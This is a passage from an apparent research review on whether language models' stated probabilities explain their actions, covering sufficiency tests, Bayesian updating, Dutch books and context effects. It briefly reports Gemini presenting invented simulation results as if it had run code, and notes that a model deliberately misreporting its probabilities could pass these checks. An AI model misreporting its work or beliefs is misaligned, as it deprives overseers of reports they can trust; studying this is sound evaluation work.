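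| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 6.1% |

These percentage gains can be small even when the replaced and kept disks fail at very different rates. For agent B, whose replaced disks fail five times as often as the ones it keeps, the best possible predictor would gain 14.7%. If the gain were 5%, about the average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, roughly 42% of the replaced disks and 18% of the kept ones would be failing. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are often nearly sufficient but need checking for each model and task. DeepSeek R1's results support checking each task, since its gain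 ranges from zero on diabetes to the largest in the table on fever.

A low gain doesn't guarantee good judgement either. An agent that replaced disks by tossing a coin would pass perfectly.

### Did every combination really fail?

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a stricter test. The researchers estimated the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the outcome helps predict the action once the stated probability is known. It is zero only if sufficiency holds exactly. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.42, and every 95% confidence interval lay above zero.

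The largest estimate of conditional mutual information was 0.42, for Llama 4 Scout on infant crying, where the prediction gain was only 0.6%. These two results can't both be accurate. With ideal predictions, adding the outcome reduces the log-loss by exactly the conditional mutual information, so 0.42 would mean a gain of more than 25%.

The repetitions may have distorted the estimate. Five answers about one patient share an outcome and often an action too. The estimate compares each answer with its three nearest neighbours, and if those are mostly repetitions of the same case, it can show a link between actions and outcomes that is due only to the repetition. A prediction test avoids this problem when all the repetitions of a case are kept together in either the training data or the test data, a precaution that Yamin and colleagues describe. The prediction gains are therefore the better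 guide to the size of the link, and 12 of the 16 were clearly above zero.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. The estimated information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is unsurprising, because recalibration can only relabel or merge the numbers a model has stated, and merging them loses information.

The researchers also gave the classifier the patient's description along with the stated probability. Adding the outcome then brought smaller gains, averaging 6.8% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 3.9% with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 2.1% for Llama 4 Scout. They consider the drop consistent with payoffs that depend on the patient, and they interpret the remaining gains as inconsistency that the context doesn't explain. The second interpretation is hard to accept because the model saw only the description, so a classifier that had fully learned how the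 model responds to descriptions could gain nothing from the outcome. Some gains more likely remained because 200 cases were too few for the classifier to learn this.

Results were better for monotonicity, with nine of the 16 combinations having a strictly positive margin, one violating the condition and six doing neither. A simpler analysis compared two actions at a time. As the stated probability rose, the choice between yes and no moved in the expected direction in every combination except Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, where half the comparisons were significant violations. Eight combinations had at least one violation in a comparison involving deferral, but some of these probably had only one violation in ten comparisons, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations of any kind.

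### Noise in the stated number

A model that acts sensibly on its probabilities can still fail sufficiency just because its reports are noisy. Suppose agent B correctly believes that some disks have a 10% chance of failing and others 50%, and replaces only the second group. If its reports are noisy, it will sometimes say 30% for disks of either kind. Among the disks for which it said 30%, half of the replaced ones and a tenth of the kept ones will be failing, as in the table.

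Noise in the actions does not cause this problem. If the agent replaces a few extra disks at random, those disks are no more likely to be failing than others with the same stated probability.

Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test, replacing the one stated probability with their latent belief, a single number inferred from 16 of a model's answers. For each level of belief, they multiplied the share of "yes" decisions by the share of "no" decisions and by the gap in outcome rates between the "yes" and "no" cases. They averaged this over cases and divided by the overall rate of the outcome. Agent B would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 33%. The highly capable models averaged less than 5%. In the disk example, that would be a gap of under 6 percentage points instead of 40.

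This is consistent with noise causing much of the failure but doesn't prove it, because the models were newer than Yamin and colleagues' and the tasks were different. The latent belief also incorporates the decision being tested, which makes the test easier to pass. A more direct check would be to average several stated probabilities for each case and rerun the original test. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, repeated answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points, and averaging five independent ones would cut that to about 4. If averaging hardly changed the prediction gain, noise would be a poor explanation for the failure.

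### Probabilities that don't add up

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities agree with each other, without looking at actions. Suppose the model doesn't know whether disk 17 has been running hot. It thinks there is a 40% chance that it has, and puts the probability of failure at 17% for a hot disk and 4% for a cool one. Its overall probability should then be

0.40 × 0.17 + 0.60 × 0.04 = 9.2%.

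This is the *law of iterated expectations*. If the model instead answers 30% when the temperature is unknown, its probabilities are inconsistent by 20.8 percentage points, or 69% of the 30% figure.

The researchers asked for all these quantities in separate prompts, using a patient characteristic in place of the temperature. As a baseline, they trained random forests, a standard statistical predictor, on the true probabilities and measured the same error. The language models' errors were typically much larger than the forests', and no language model did consistently better than the others. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

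An agent that states 30% for disk 17 and acts on 30% can pass both decision tests, because neither test measures what probability it would state if it knew the temperature. Conversely, a model could calculate 9.2% correctly whenever someone asks for a probability but choose its actions in some other way. Its stated probabilities would then be coherent but wouldn't explain its actions. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly argues that coherence alone is too weak to identify anything belief-like in a model's internal representations.

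### What a pass proves

Yamin and colleagues prove the converse result that if both conditions hold exactly, some nearly rational agent whose real probabilities are the stated ones would produce the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. (This proof allows C to be convex rather than strictly convex.) A pass therefore shows that the reports could drive the actions but doesn't prove it, and the researchers say their tests can only falsify that claim.

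The test can't detect a context effect that is the same for every disk. Suppose a model gives accurate probabilities in bare questions, but in the maintenance task it multiplies the odds of failure by 4.3 for every disk, which turns 9% into 30%. If it treats a missed failure as 4 times as costly as a needless replacement, it will act exactly like an agent that uses accurate probabilities and treats a missed failure as 17 times as costly. An experimenter who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell the two apart. Only a context effect that differs between disks with the same bare answer can show up as a failure of sufficiency.

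A model that deliberately misreports its probabilities can pass for the same reason. If it halves every probability before stating it, 30% becomes 15% and 9% becomes 4.5%. Disks with different real probabilities still get different stated ones, in the same order, so both conditions hold. Testing with known payoffs or checking calibration could expose this model. A model that states 5% for every disk but replaces the ones it considers dangerous would fail sufficiency, although the failure would look much like noise.

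Inferring the payoffs from the model's choices doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to take on contracts. It used each model's decisions and stated chances of success to work out how much the model would have to value different amounts of wealth for those decisions to be rational. In every case the value rose with wealth, as a rational agent's should, and the paper concludes that the decisions were approximately rational. But a model that overstated all its chances could still pass, because the fitted values would make it look more cautious about money.

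Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, takes the sufficiency results as a reason to describe models as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks with one unknown and a short list of actions. He adds that much work remains in more complicated settings.

### Running the tests on an agent

In the data centre, the experimenter could ask for the probability in a branched copy of the run and let the original run decide what to do with the disk. Testing sufficiency also requires knowing the true state of every disk, including the ones the agent kept. If engineers examine only the replaced disks, the experimenter can't compare them with the kept ones. The experimenter can still test monotonicity and the law of iterated expectation, because neither test requires outcomes.

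Grouping the stated probabilities can make a consistent agent fail the test. For example, a group covering 10% to 30% might contain 100 disks at 12% and 100 at 28%. An agent with a 20% threshold replaces only the disks at 28%. If its probabilities are accurate, 28% of the replaced disks and 12% of the kept ones are failing, so the agent appears to have hidden information. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer disks in each.

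If the groups are very wide, there are too few of them for any pattern to violate monotonicity. When the payoffs are completely unknown, a violation is possible only with at least three groups for two actions, or at least four for three actions. With many small groups, chance alone will produce reversals, and because the margin depends on the smallest rise, chance variation in a single group can make it negative.

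The number of disks required depends on how small a difference in failure rates the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose the stated probability of failure is 30% and the agent replaces half the disks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 42% failure rate among the replaced disks and 18% among the kept ones, the experimenter needs a little over 100 disks. Detecting a difference between 33% and 27% takes about 1,800. The disks must all be different, because asking about the same disk five times makes the stated probability more precise but adds no new outcome.

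## Checking how probabilities change as evidence arrives step by step

A bare question contains all the evidence at once, whereas an agent receives it in pieces, sometimes hours apart. If the pieces add up to the same evidence, the agent's final probability should match its answer to the bare question. The change after each piece should also follow Bayes' rule. Checking both is useful because an agent can make errors that cancel out and still reach the right final probability.

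### Two alarms, one after the other

Suppose a second monitor, with the same error rates as the first, also raises an alarm for disk 17. Assume that the monitors err independently, so that among failing disks, and separately among healthy ones, an alarm from one monitor makes an alarm from the other neither more nor less likely. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of failure by 10:

1 : 99 → 10 : 99 → 100 : 99

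The probability that the disk is failing rises from 1% to 9.2% after the first alarm and to 50.3% after the second. A bare question that presents both alarms at once gives the same result. A failing disk sets off both monitors with probability 0.90² = 0.81 and a healthy disk does so with probability 0.09² = 0.0081, so the two alarms together multiply the odds of failure by 100.

The experimenter needs three numbers from the model: one after each alarm in the task, and one from a bare question with both alarms. Here are some patterns that could appear:

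| After first alarm | After second alarm | Both alarms in a bare question | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 50% | 50% | Correct updating |
| 30% | 81% | 50% | Overreacts to the first alarm, then updates correctly from its own number |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | Overreacts to the first alarm, then recalculates from all the evidence |
| 3.1% | 9.2% | 9.2% | Gives each alarm half its proper weight in log-odds |
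| 9.2% | 9.2% | 50% | Ignores the second alarm in the task, perhaps taking it for a copy |

Comparing only the last answer with the pooled one would miss the errors in the third and fourth rows. In the second row, an agent that says 30% and then 81% gives the wrong probability, but it has weighed the second alarm correctly, because its log-odds rose by the correct 2.303. The experimenter should therefore report both the change in log-odds at each step and the distance from the correct posterior.

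Bayes' rule also requires an agent's current probability to equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Before the second monitor reports, an agent at 9.2% should expect an alarm with probability 16.4%. An alarm would raise its answer to 50.3%, and no alarm would lower it to 1.1%. The weighted average is 9.2%, so an agent that can predict which way its probability will move on average has made a mistake. Checking for this mistake applies the iterated expectation test of Yamin and colleagues to evidence that has yet to arrive. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls a closely related condition the martingale property and cites earlier experiments in which language models violated it.

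Direct tests of step-by-step updating have given mixed results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models updated in a Bayesian way once they had seen enough flips of a biased coin. *BayesBench* (2026) spreads evidence over the turns of a conversation and compares the model's updates with those of a Bayesian reasoner. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones accumulated evidence better, but their updates matched the Bayesian posterior only occasionally.

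### Dutch books

Checking a model's updates makes little sense if its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues tested for consistency using *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate chat, it gave a 55% chance that the winner would not be a Democrat. Someone with these probabilities should be willing to pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a Democrat wins, and 55 cents for one that pays $1 if anyone else does. Exactly one of the contracts will pay out, so the buyer spends $1.05 to receive $1. If the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, the loss comes from selling the contracts instead. Gemma 4 31B gave a 15% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before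 September 2026, and an 80% chance that it would not. Someone with these probabilities should be willing to sell the two contracts for a total of 95 cents, and would then owe the buyer $1.

The researchers tested three rules, shown here with answers that Gemini gave in separate chats:

| Rule | Requirement | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 35% for a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan, 88% for none |
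| Monotonicity | A narrower event is no more likely than a broader one | 60% for Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbass, 80% for at least 75% |
| Extensionality | Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | 3% for "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, 10% for a death toll that reaches "four figures" |

The test used ten scenarios for each rule, based on questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, and three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question was asked in its own chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions were asked one after another in a single chat, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

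Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across separate chats. This matters here because a bare question and an agent's task are always separate conversations. Within a single chat, the model can simply subtract its earlier answer of 50% from 100%, which makes the two answers consistent without making either accurate. The experimenter should ask about disk 17 in a new branch after each alarm, so that the model can't see its earlier answers.

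But noise probably inflates the rates for separate chats. The researchers counted even a tiny difference as a violation, and they sampled the answers with some randomness. They don't describe a baseline in which they repeated the same question. Suppose a model answers 30% six times out of ten and 35% otherwise, whatever the wording. Two of its answers will differ 48% of the time, so the researchers would count a violation of extensionality in almost half of all scenarios, even though the wording has no effect. However, noise of a few points would not easily explain the answers of 35% and 88%, which add up to 123%.

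One of the ten normalisation pairs is also faulty. Its two outcomes are that Elon Musk is "removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and that he still holds the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigned before then, neither would be true, so a coherent model could give the two outcomes probabilities that add up to less than 100%.

### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues next tested whether models update correctly over a sequence of observations. In 20 Questions, a model had to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It kept a list of candidate animals, adding and removing entries after each answer.

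The game allows a direct comparison between pooled and separate evidence, using only the model's own judgements. For the pooled version, the model judged how well each candidate fitted all the answers so far. For the separate version, it estimated how likely each answer was for each candidate, and ordinary software multiplied each candidate's estimates. Suppose two candidates, an otter and a beaver, remain after three answers. Judging each answer separately, the model gives the otter 90%, 90% and 90%, and the beaver 90%, 90% and 30%. The products are 0.729 and 0.243, so the otter should have a probability of 75%. If the model considers all three answers together and rates both animals at 80%, the otter gets only 50%.

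The researchers measured the disagreement with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each possibility, it takes the logarithm of the correct probability divided by the model's probability, then averages these logarithms using the correct probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. For disk 17 after one alarm, answering 30% instead of 9.2% gives a divergence of 0.13, while ruling out failure gives 0.96 (with zeros replaced by one in a million, as in the study, to keep the figure finite). The penalty for ruling out a possibility too early is deliberately large, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

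Without reasoning, none of the five models stayed consistent for more than a few questions. They were the open models Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4. The researchers also ran a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions. The models gave the right animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than this agent did, and the weaker models hardly ever identified the animal.

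All three models that supported reasoning improved substantially when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reasoning, because the researchers also changed how they measured probabilities. They used token probabilities for non-reasoning models and stated probabilities for reasoning models, and the two methods can disagree even when nothing else changes.

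Multiplication is also an imperfect standard. Jerboas are either nocturnal or not, so any uncertainty about that comes from gaps in the model's information. If two questions both depend on whether jerboas are nocturnal, multiplying the answers counts the same doubt twice. The model's pooled judgement might then reasonably differ from the product.

### Invented proteins with an exact answer

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld for the study, and its correct answer doesn't depend on the model being tested. Each of its five worlds contains eight invented types of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The prompt includes every probability distribution the model needs. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the posterior is a short calculation using Bayes' rule.

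One small example starts with four equally likely proteins. An experiment then measures an attribute at −1.4657, a value about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase and practically impossible for the other two. The correct posterior is therefore 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7%, as if the value were only 1.8 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase. With reasoning, it gave the exact posterior.

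This was typical. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did little better than guessing. With reasoning, the newer models' divergence from the correct posterior was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of reasoning budget. Models also kept checking correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of compute in an agent that has to update at every step.

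ProteinWorld used stated probabilities both with and without reasoning, so it is better evidence for the benefit of reasoning than 20 Questions.

It is weaker evidence about agents. At each step, the prompt repeats the original probabilities and lists every result so far, so the model never has to start from its own previous answer. Software then chooses the next experiment by calculating which should be most informative given the model's current probabilities. The model is therefore answering a series of bare questions, each with more evidence than the last. An agent that has to find the monitor's error rates in an old log, without being asked for a posterior, could do much worse.

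In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes influence each other and each experiment depends on several of them. No simple formula gives the posterior, but a computer can approximate it by simulating many proteins. Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for one such problem:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
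| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation, then reported invented results as though it had run one. In the same situation, Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer. When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it oversimplified the problem and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. Across all 40 runs with code, its divergence and its disadvantage against the Bayesian agent both fell to nearly zero.

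These results make a general inability to use Bayes' rule an unlikely explanation for a faulty update, at least in recent reasoning models given clearly stated evidence. They also suggest that the bare question and the task should give the model the same tools and the same opportunity to reason. If the model can run code only in the task, that difference alone may explain a gap between its answers.

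Reasoning may also reduce the need for separate software to update the probabilities. An earlier system, BED-LLM, uses a model only to estimate how likely a particular answer is for a particular animal, and does the rest of the calculation in ordinary code. Filbry and colleagues found that three recent reasoning models identified animals about as well when a single prompt described the procedure and the models carried it out themselves. That comparison measured only how often the models identified the animal, so it doesn't show that their probabilities were consistent throughout. The researchers still recommend storing an agent's current probabilities explicitly, so that they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

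### Updating from the model's own numbers

Outside an invented world, there is often no known correct posterior. An experimenter can still ask a model for its starting probability and for how likely the evidence is under each possibility, then check whether its probability after seeing the evidence follows from them. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability that a disk is failing, an 80% probability that the monitor raises an alarm for a failing disk, and a 10% probability that it raises one for a healthy disk. After an alarm, the model's probability that the disk is failing should be about 14%, and an answer of 30% would be inconsistent with its other estimates.

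Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, turn this idea into a measure called the *information processing gap*. They treat the model as a rule that takes in prior beliefs and evidence and puts out new beliefs, and Chen and colleagues define the gap as "the deviation from Bayes updates". According to Filbry and colleagues, the study calculates a Kullback–Leibler divergence over four fixed hypotheses, using priors and likelihoods that the model itself supplied. The gap is zero if the model's posterior is exactly what those numbers imply. The idea goes back to a 1988 result by the statistician Arnold Zellner, who showed that Bayes' rule neither loses nor adds information. (*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this depends on how one measures information, so a gap above zero is a departure from Bayes' rule and not necessarily from every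 reasonable way of handling evidence.)

Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often worked better on the task than exact Bayesian calculations from the model's probabilities. The researchers take this to mean that those probabilities were wrong.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1% of disks are failing and that the monitor detects 90% of them, but puts the false-alarm rate at 2% instead of 9%. Those estimates imply that it should answer 31% after an alarm. If it answers 10% instead, it has a sizeable information processing gap, but it is very close to the correct 9.2%. An engineer who closed the gap by forcing the model to follow Bayes' rule would move its answer to 31% and make it less accurate. The gap shows that the model's estimates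 and answer are inconsistent, but not which number to change.

Small gaps can also be systematic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes the same comparison for judgements about men and women. In three of its four combinations of model and gender, the model never reported a posterior above the one implied by its own numbers. The models' errors were much closer to zero than the human participants' errors, but nearly all were in the same direction, so they don't average out over many cases.

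### Why agreement at one moment is not enough

Two versions can give the same probability now and still diverge as soon as new evidence arrives. Suppose an agent doesn't know the failure rate in a new batch of disks and has to learn it by inspecting them. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, and k of the first n disks are failing, the probability that the next one is failing is

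(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One failing disk out of 18 gives an estimate of 2/20, and 19 out of 198 gives 20/200, so both estimates are 10%. Now suppose five of the next ten disks are failing. The first estimate rises to 7/30, or 23%, and the second only to 25/210, or 12%. At the company's 20% threshold, only an agent that had first inspected 18 disks should start replacing untested ones.

This problem arises when the agent is learning a rate, such as how often a new monitor is wrong. It doesn't arise for disk 17, because the monitors' error rates are fixed and stated, and an ideal agent needs only the current probability to respond correctly to the next alarm.

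Li and colleagues distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations it is worth. To measure the weight, they prepare a model with different proportions of heads in past coin tosses, add m new tosses, and estimate two effects on the final answer. Let a be the effect of the old proportion and S the effect of the new one. The weight is then

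w = m × a / S.

After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer who starts by considering all biases equally likely has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. The formula uses a ratio, so a model that pulls all its answers towards 50% still gets the right weight if it treats old and new tosses equally.

The researchers selected cases in which a model gave the same estimate for a sequence of 64 tosses as for a summary of its counts, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In five of the six models run locally, the two estimates then diverged, with one changing 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as the other. The estimate that changed less was sometimes the one based on the sequence and sometimes the one based on the summary. Larger models did no better, as the weight given to the first 64 tosses was no closer to 64 at 397 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

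The wording of the question also changed how much weight the stated rate received. The researchers told one model a rate of heads, then asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and how likely the next toss was to be heads, which have the same correct answer. New evidence never moved the answer to one question, while for the other the stated rate had as much weight as 54 observed tosses. An experimenter who words the question differently in the bare and agentic versions could therefore find agreement before new evidence arrives and a large gap afterwards.

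A model's answer can even have almost no evidence behind it. Li and colleagues added a pattern to the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models, which made the models answer as though they had seen a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not. Someone who saw only the altered models' answers before the new tosses would have thought they held an ordinary belief.

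Li and colleagues propose that the models keep an answer but not the evidence for it, and work out the answer's weight again each time from the text in their context. That would explain why writing the counts down first brought the weights close to 64. The models relied on the written count even when it was wrong, so an agent that miscounts in a summary will probably carry the mistake into all its later updates.

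To test for this in the data centre, the experimenter can compare the model's estimated failure rates in the bare question and the task, then add the same ten inspection results to both and compare again. If the estimates agree at first but differ once the results are added, the model gives the old evidence a different weight in the question than in the task.

### From observation to belief to action

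In games with hidden information, software can calculate what a player should believe at each move, so researchers can check whether a model's beliefs follow from the evidence and whether its actions follow from its beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-player games, Kuhn poker extended to 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one player who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained linear probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' activations just before each move. They also asked the models directly about the same facts.

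The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports in every comparison but one of the five, the secret word, which required a different kind of probe. Because a probe might do the inference itself, the researchers also trained an equally simple predictor on the observations in the prompt. This predictor came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting past moves, but stayed near chance on two harder problems. The models had apparently worked out something about the game that they did not report.

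The probes became less accurate when a problem required several steps of inference, and they showed that the first and most recent rounds had too much influence on the model's beliefs. Over many rounds, these beliefs also drifted away from Bayesian updating, even though the prompts were short. Testing an agent only at the start of a task could miss this drift.

The last link, from beliefs to actions, was also weak. The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action for the beliefs that the probes found. Putting those beliefs into the prompt did not consistently raise their earnings, which suggests that they had trouble turning beliefs into actions. But the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes may have picked up information that the models could not use. The 95% figure may therefore partly reflect that extra information,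 not just the models' failure to act on their own beliefs.

In a smaller poker study, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain examined whether a model learns from its opponent's behaviour. They collected 1,084 probability estimates from Llama 3.1 70B. The estimates were slightly closer to a posterior based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions, so the model apparently gave the actions too little weight.

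In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for their beliefs throughout five games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. The models made about 1.2 million decisions, with no memory of earlier hands. After each decision, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model for the probabilities of the opponent's hidden cards or other private information, without showing it what it had chosen.

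The researchers compared these probabilities with the Bayesian posterior for an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, one that no other player can exploit. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For disk 17, the distance between 9% and 30% is 0.21. The models' average distances were between 0.250 and 0.288. That is better than giving every possibility the same probability, which scored 0.34 to 0.35, but worse than repeating the initial probabilities without ever updating, which would have scored 0.17 to 0.23.

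Giving the models a summary and a transcript of recent hands increased the distance, for example from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen2.5 14B. Some of this may not be error, because one of the four opponents bet whenever it could, and a model that inferred this from the transcript should have moved away from the equilibrium posterior.

The researchers calculated the best response to each stated belief. Without memory, the models chose it 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. Some of this agreement was not evidence that the models acted on their beliefs, because the model's action never changed with the state of the game in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium player varied its actions. Where the models did respond to the state, Qwen and Mistral Nemo acted partly in line with their stated beliefs, with agreement 19 and 17 percentage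 points above chance, but OLMo 2 did not, with agreement 4 points below chance.

However, the prompts for beliefs and actions were not matched. The belief prompt described an opponent who could not be exploited and gave a three-step recipe for updating, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. A bet from an equilibrium player is evidence of a good card, but a bet from someone who bets with every card is not. A model could report a belief that suits the first opponent and sensibly choose an action that suits the second, and the score would count this as an inconsistency. Kingston and colleagues call the difference in framing the main alternative explanation for the low agreement, and they plan to repeat the experiment with matched prompts. Until then, their results show that the models' reported beliefs and actions agree poorly in these games, but not whether a model failed to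 act on its belief or had a different belief when it acted.

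## Finding whether the surrounding text moves the probability

In the maintenance task, the alarm for disk 17 appears alongside old logs, a monitoring dashboard, hours of earlier reading and perhaps an engineer's opinion. The experimenter adds these to the bare question one at a time, then in combination, to find out which of them move the answer from 9% to 30%.

### One feature at a time, then together

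Take two features, a set of logs from machines unconnected with disk 17 and a professional-looking dashboard that shows the same alarm and error rates as the plain text. Here are a model's average answers in the four possible versions:

| | Plain text | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| No logs | 9% | 18% |
| Irrelevant logs | 10% | 30% |

In log-odds, the logs alone add 0.12 and the dashboard alone adds 0.80. If the model wrongly treated the two as independent pieces of evidence, their effects would add up on this scale, and the version with both would be 0.91 above the bare question, at about 20%. The model's actual answer is 30%, which is another 0.55 higher. This extra is an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when the features occur together. An experimenter who tested each feature separately would conclude that the logs have little effect and would explain less than two-thirds of the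 gap between 9% and 30%.

Interactions also make the results harder to interpret when each version adds one element to the last. If the experimenter adds the logs first, they seem to contribute 0.12 and the dashboard 1.35. If the dashboard comes first, it seems to contribute 0.80 and the logs 0.67. Neither order is more correct than the other. The experimenter needs all four versions (neither element, logs only, dashboard only, and both) to see that the logs matter mainly when there is a dashboard.

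An interaction takes more answers to detect than a simple difference, because the estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.55 requires about 66 independent answers in each of the four versions, compared with 33 per version for a simple difference of the same size. (Detecting the 0.12 from the logs alone would take about 740 per version, so a change from 9% to 10% could easily be noise or rounding.)

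Testing more features does not necessarily require more answers in total, because every answer contributes to the estimate of every effect. Four features make 16 combinations, and about 17 answers per combination are enough to detect an interaction of 0.55 between any two features, averaged over the settings of the other two.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) adds features to a prompt in steps. The basic prompt contains 60 daily returns of a share and a request for the probability of a later event. Other versions add a forecasting procedure, the company's name, or the name and a news headline. A changed answer is not always a context effect. The procedure is not evidence about the share, but the name could lead the model to use facts about the company, and the headline may well be news that should change the forecast.

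*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrites consumer complaints in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of wealth. Two GPT models wrote separate sets of rewrites and each judged only its own set, so a difference between their results could come from the judging or from the rewriting. To avoid this problem in the data centre, the experimenter should give every model the same logs and dashboard.

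### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Nonsense can't be evidence about the right answer, so it makes the cleanest test. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They collected 20 answers to each question without the nonsense and 20 with it, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. The table shows results for five models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. All columns after the first are in percentage points, and the last two exclude the change that Zhang and colleagues estimated would come from random variation alone.

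| Model | Accuracy without nonsense (%) | Change in overall accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

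DeepSeek became better at some questions and worse at others, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Signed differences between disks can cancel in the same way.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a list of sensitive questions made using one model won't help with another. Models' results changed somewhat more on questions where their original answers varied, but this variation did not predict whether the results would improve or get worse.

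Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. For GPT-5.4, the change in a question's probability with ten tokens was almost unrelated to the change with 10,000 (a correlation of 0.08). A test with short filler text is therefore a poor guide to how a long log affects an agent. The researchers also tried random web pages and earlier exchanges about other questions. The earlier exchanges caused the largest average change per question, and they most resemble what an agent accumulates as it works through several jobs.

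Telling GPT-4.1 to work step by step reduced its average change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. With GPT-5.4, a little reasoning removed much of the instability, but some questions were still badly affected even with a lot of reasoning. At that level, the calculation errors had mostly gone, and the remaining failures came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

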